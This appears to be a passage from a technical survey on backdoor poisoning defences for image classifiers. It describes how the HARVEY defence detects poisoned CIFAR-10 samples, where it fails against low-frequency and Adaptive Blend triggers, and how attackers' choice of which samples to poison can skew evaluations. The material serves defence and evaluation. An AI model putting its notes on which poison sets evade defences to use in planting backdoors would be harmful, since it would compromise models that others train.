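In HARVEY, the defender trains a network that is as strongly backdoored as possible and uses it to recognise poisoned samples, rather than looking for clean ones directly. Zhao and Wressnegger argue that this approach is easier because a backdoor is simpler to learn than the ordinary task.

The score is the reverse cross-entropy, which for a sample with label $y$ reduces to

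$$R(x) = C\,(1 - p_y),$$

where $C$ is a constant. A low score means that the network agrees with the label. With two classes, this score ranks samples exactly as RD does. An attacker using RD keeps the poisoned samples with high scores, while HARVEY looks for poisoned samples among the low ones.

The defender first trains a network on all the data for 20 epochs and marks the half with the lowest scores as suspicious. If 10% of the data are poisoned and all the poisoned samples fall in this half, they make up 20% of it. The defender then trains a new network on the suspicious half and makes it unlearn the rest. This network learns the backdoor better and the ordinary task worse, so its scores separate poisoned from clean samples more clearly. The defender uses it to score the whole data set again, passes the most suspicious samples to the next round, and continues for 20 rounds. In the plotted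 example, the split stabilised after about ten rounds.

By then, the network also gives low scores to clean images of the target class, because it tends to assign that class to everything. The network from the first round still recognises many of these images, so the defender uses it to return them to the clean set. The defender then trains the final model only on the samples judged clean.

The concentration of poisoned samples makes an attacker's scores less informative, but it helps this defender, who only needs every poisoned sample to score lower than the clean ones. HARVEY also rescores the full data set in every round, so it can reclassify a sample that it got wrong earlier.

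In the original experiments, attack success on CIFAR-10 was below 2% for all six attacks and both networks tested. Against Blend with a ResNet18, HARVEY caught all 5,000 poisoned images and discarded about 2,200 clean ones, roughly 5% of the clean data. Clean accuracy fell by less than one point.

HARVEY did less well in the later comparison. It still kept the success rates of six of the eight attacks on CIFAR-10 to about 2% or less, but an attack with a smooth, low-frequency trigger averaged 40% and Adaptive Blend averaged 75%. The low-frequency attack's success rate had a spread of 51 points over five runs, which suggests that the defence failed almost completely in some runs and worked in the others. A likely reason is that each round builds on the one before. If the first network doesn't learn the poisoned samples faster than the clean ones, the next one trains on the wrong subset and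 may reinforce the mistake.

Results for the other defences also changed between the two papers. With a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Blend succeeded 99.9% of the time against DBD in the 2025 experiments, which poisoned 10% of the data, but 7.3% in the 2026 experiments, which poisoned 5%. Results from a single test condition are therefore weak evidence about any of these defences.

### Testing defences on chosen poison sets

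When Li and colleagues tested FUS sets against backdoor defences, the selected sets did better than random ones. The selected samples may have been harder to detect, but they also produced a stronger backdoor to begin with, so more of it may have remained after a defence removed the same share of samples. To separate these effects, an evaluator would have to compare selected and random sets with equal attack success before the defence and count how many poisoned samples survive it.

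The experiments on ABCS and HARVEY do not include poison sets chosen by FUS, FUS++ or PFS. For HARVEY, the researchers picked the poisoned images at random, and their only adaptive test changed the clean data by duplicating one image. The low attack success rates in these experiments therefore apply to typical poison sets. Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments used 2,500 or more poisoned images per set, so repeating them with new random sets would rarely produce an exceptional set.

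The choice of which samples to poison matters most for much smaller sets, on which these defences have been tested less. When Zhao and Wressnegger lowered the poisoning ratio to 1%, the network learned the backdoor more slowly and ABCS let slightly more poisoned samples through, although attack success stayed below 5%. Wu, Han and colleagues planted backdoors with about a tenth of that ratio. A defence that depends on the network learning poisoned samples early could behave differently at such low ratios, even if the poisoned samples were chosen at random.

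Testing a defence only on random poison sets does not show how it handles chosen ones, and the difference can be large, as the fine-tuning experiments by Muhamed and colleagues showed. Evaluators should test a defence on sets of several sizes from several selection methods, and report both the worst and the mean result. They should also check that each search found a stronger set than random selection did, since a failed search can make a defence look robust.
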